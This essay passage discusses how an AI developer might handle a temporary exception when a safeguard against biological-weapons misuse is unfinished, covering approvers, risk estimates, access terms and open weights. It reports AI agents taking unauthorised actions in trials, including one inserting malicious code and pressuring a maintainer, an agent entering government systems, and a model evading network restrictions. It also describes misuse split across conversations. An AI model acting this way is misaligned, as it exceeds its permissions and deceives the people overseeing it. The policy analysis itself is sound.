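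The people at risk may not know that a model exists. During cybersecurity trials recorded by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions without authorisation in 10 of 122 runs, UA.News reports. In one of the worst cases, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and to persuade its maintainer to accept the change. At NASA, people must consent, directly or through a representative, before a programme manager takes a risk with their safety, but AI developers have no similar way to ask the public for consent.

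Developers also have much less experience to learn from than banks. Berg could study 76,000 mortgage applications and see which loans defaulted within two years. A developer handles a few dangerous models a year and may never learn that one of them helped someone plan an attack. Several exceptions without a known disaster are therefore weak evidence that the next one is safe.

A trading desk can usually get back under its limit by selling. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI has a system that can stop its research models from producing more output within 35 seconds. But a developer can't take back what users have already learned from a model, and once it has published the weights, it can't switch off the copies other people run.

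Nuclear power is a closer comparison, although nuclear engineers have failure records that AI developers lack. The public bears the risk, so an outside regulator decides whether a plant may depart from its licence, but it won't allow a plant to exceed a safety limit.

### A request for early access

Suppose that a developer's tests find that a new model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. The company's policy requires four layers of protection, similar to those that Anthropic planned in 2024:

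- controls on who can use the model
- classifiers that check each conversation as it happens
- slower monitoring that examines conversations afterwards
- a team that finds and closes ways around the safeguards.

The slower monitoring is meant to catch someone who splits a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts and asks them over several days. Engineers expect to finish it in 30 days. In the meantime, the product team wants to give 200 vetted laboratories access to the model on the company's servers so that they can start using it for vaccine research.

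#### Classifying the request

This is a request for a temporary exception, by the same test used for a bank's requests. If the company agreed to it and changed nothing else, the model would still be above the threshold with a safeguard missing, so the request isn't a change of measurement. The requirement would return after 30 days, and finishing the monitoring would bring the company back into compliance.

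The product team could get the same access without an exception by arguing that vetted laboratories don't need the slower monitoring and belong in a category with weaker requirements. This can be legitimate. In November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical-rated model built to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to give trusted users a model with fewer safeguards, but only if it showed that other controls provided equivalent assurance. Unless the product team can show the same, it should openly ask for an exception.

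The team might instead ask for new tests to show that the model is below the threshold after all. The company should settle that question first, and keep the full safeguards until it has.

#### Choosing an approver

Banks require more senior approval for larger excesses over a limit. An AI developer can't measure a missing safeguard as, for example, 20% over its limit, but it can set the level of approval by how severe the harm could be and whether it could undo the decision. Any exception for a missing safeguard against biological weapons then needs approval at the highest level.

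The exception should need approval from both the chief executive and a committee of directors with no financial stake in the release. The committee should have to agree because the company gains from early access while outsiders bear most of the risk. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could play this role. The chief executive should sign so that someone who runs the company is responsible for what happens. The head of product can make the case for the laboratories but shouldn't have a vote.

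#### Reviewing the risk

Reviewers from outside the product team should test the setup the laboratories would use. They could pose as laboratory employees and try to get dangerous help while the slower monitoring is off, both in one conversation and by splitting the request over several days. They should check how thoroughly the company vetted a sample of the laboratories, and ask the engineers privately whether 30 days is realistic. The reviewers need to be free to talk to any employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots".

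They can estimate the added risk in roughly the way the NRC does:

added probability = chance that someone misuses an account × extra chance that they get past the safeguards × chance that this leads to a catastrophe

Suppose that each laboratory has a 1 in 2,000 chance over the 30 days that an employee or a thief misuses its account. With 200 laboratories, the chance of at least one misuse is:

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^200 ≈ 9.5%

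If the missing safeguard raises the chance of success from 1% to 5%, and one success in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe, the added probability is:

9.5% × 4% × 0.1% ≈ 4 in a million

With only 20 laboratories, the chance of misuse falls to about 1% and the added probability to 0.4 in a million. If staff read the conversations until the monitoring is ready, they might cut the extra chance of success from 4 percentage points to 1, which would lower the added probability to 0.1 in a million.

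All of these inputs are invented, and a real developer would have little evidence for the last one. If one success in 100 led to a catastrophe, each result would be ten times as high. The committee therefore can't use the calculation to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It is more useful for comparing versions of the request, because changing the last input multiplies all their results by the same factor. The risk from 20 laboratories with staff reading the conversations is about a fortieth of the risk from 200 laboratories without that monitoring.

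#### Setting the conditions

The committee should ask which laboratories can't wait a month. Perhaps 20 are working on a current outbreak, and the rest would like to start sooner. The committee could reasonably approve those 20 and refuse the other 180, provided that the reviewers tried to get dangerous help and failed. If none of the laboratories has an urgent need, the committee should refuse the whole request, since the company would be adding a risk of catastrophe to save a few weeks.

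Reading every conversation is also more practical with fewer laboratories. If each laboratory has 50 conversations a day and a trained reader can examine 100 a day, 20 laboratories need 10 readers. The original request would need 100 readers, and the company would probably start checking only a sample.

The approval might set these terms:

- **Users:** Only named employees of the 20 laboratories may use the model, and only for the project that the company approved.
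- **Controls:** The classifiers stay on. Someone reads each laboratory's conversations together by the next working day.
- **Model:** The approval covers the version that the reviewers tested. A more capable version needs a new request.
- **Early end:** Access stops if someone steals an account, if a reader suspects misuse, or if testers find a reliable way around the classifiers.
- **Responsibility:** A named executive outside the product team makes sure that the company meets these terms.
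- **Expiry:** The company's systems cut off access 30 days after the request, unless the reviewers have confirmed that the slower monitoring works.

If the review takes a week, the laboratories get only 23 days of early access. The expiry date shouldn't move to make up for this, because the engineers promised to finish the monitoring by then, and a later date would give them an extension that nobody had examined.

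#### If the monitoring is late

The executive should check progress on day 20. If the engineers are behind, the company should warn the laboratories then that they may lose access, so that they don't pressure it at the last minute. If the monitoring isn't ready on day 30, access ends without anyone having to decide. Any access after that is a breach. The safety staff on duty should be able to stop it without asking permission, and they should tell the committee the same day.

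The committee should also decide in advance whom to tell outside the company if a reader suspects misuse, and how quickly. According to UA.News, an OpenAI agent meant to research health spending got into Australian government systems in June 2026, and the Australian authorities complained that OpenAI took almost three months to report it. With a delay that long, the exception in this example would end well before anyone outside the company could respond.

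The exception register should record the missing safeguard, the reviewers' findings, the terms, the date access ended and any near misses. It should also record that the other 180 laboratories were refused access, because the product team may request access for them again in smaller groups. If the same monitoring is still unfinished when the company's next model arrives, the new request is a renewal, and the stricter rules for renewals should apply. The company could publish a summary that leaves out details an attacker could use.

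### General release and open weights

The committee should refuse, however, if the product team wants to release the model to everyone for the same 30 days. Vetting was one of the main protections, and a general release removes it. If the model had a million users and only one in 100,000 tried to misuse it, the company should expect about ten attempts, and its staff couldn't read all the conversations.

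The company might still be able to release a restricted version of the model. When a required safeguard was late, Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or passing questions on a dangerous subject to a less capable model. If the developer in the example blocked detailed biology answers for everyone outside the 20 laboratories, and the reviewers couldn't get around the block, most users could have the model for other purposes. OpenAI similarly restricted Astra's most advanced cyber features.

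Permission to publish the weights for 30 days is in effect permanent. People will have copied the weights by the second day, and the developer can't enforce conditions or end access early. Finishing the slower monitoring would not help, since it runs only on the developer's servers. Anthropic noted in 2025 that a model with public weights might be unable to pass its tests for resistance to misuse, because people can easily remove safeguards by training the model further.

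| | 20 vetted laboratories | General release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can replace the missing safeguard? | Staff who read the conversations | A reliable block on dangerous biology | Nothing that the developer controls |
| What happens on day 30? | Access ends unless the monitoring works | The block stays until the monitoring works | Copies remain in use |
| Decision | Approve if the need is urgent | Refuse the full model, and consider a restricted one | Refuse |

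The developer could still publish the weights, but it would have to treat the decision as permanent. It would need strong evidence that the model wouldn't be dangerous even if someone removed every safeguard, and a model that has crossed the threshold is unlikely to meet that test.

If a model's weights are stolen, the effect is much the same as if they had been published. A developer should therefore be stricter about gaps in the security of its weights than about gaps in its monitoring, even if each would last only 30 days. Anthropic's 2025 policy made this distinction. If even temporary measures couldn't adequately guard a model against misuse, the company would withdraw the model until it met the required standard, but if they couldn't protect the weights from theft, it would delete the weights.

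### Whether to have an exception procedure at all

One could argue that a policy on catastrophic risks shouldn't have an exception procedure. Staff would learn from it that they can negotiate over safeguards, and product teams would start to plan around getting permission. An employee who objects to a release could no longer just point to a missing safeguard, and would have to show that the approvers were wrong to excuse it. A procedure could also weaken California's requirement that developers follow their published safety frameworks, because a developer whose framework allowed exceptions could depart from its usual safeguards without violating it.

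Recent events give this view some support by showing that developers can stop when they choose to. OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September, according to IT之家. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to safety incidents. Companies that can accept delays like these may not need a way to avoid a 30-day wait for a safeguard.

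The argument for an exception procedure is that developers depart from their policies even without one, in ways that are harder to see or last longer. When Anthropic's tests were three days late, the company permanently changed the required interval between tests. It concluded from its shortfalls in 2024 that its policy needed more flexibility, and later versions replaced many definite requirements with broader judgements. An exception procedure might have let it keep more of the old requirements, because staff could have sought an exception when one didn't fit. This is speculative, since Anthropic had other reasons for the changes.

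A procedure also doesn't guarantee that people will use it. JPMorgan had one in 2012, but still got its London traders back under their limit by changing the model that measured their risk. A developer that adopts an exception procedure should therefore require the same approval for any change to a threshold or safeguard made while a model's release depends on it. The change should also lapse after a few months unless the board confirms it when no release depends on it.

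The disagreement is largely about what a developer would do without an exception procedure. A procedure can only make things worse if the developer would otherwise wait until the safeguard was ready. But if it would release the model anyway, by finding a reading of its policy that allowed this, a procedure at least produces a named approver and an end date. What a developer would do probably depends on the requirement. Companies are likely to miss test deadlines and break documentation rules whatever their policies require, and most of these lapses do little harm, so an exception procedure suits them well. It can also suit limited access to a model on the developer's own servers. A strict rule is better for publishing a model's weights, or for security gaps that could let someone steal them, because the developer couldn't end the exception once others had the weights.

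A developer could also record exceptions in documents it already has to write. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This documentation could list each missing safeguard, who agreed to go without it and when that permission ends. If the list were empty, anyone who later found a safeguard missing would know that nobody had approved the omission.
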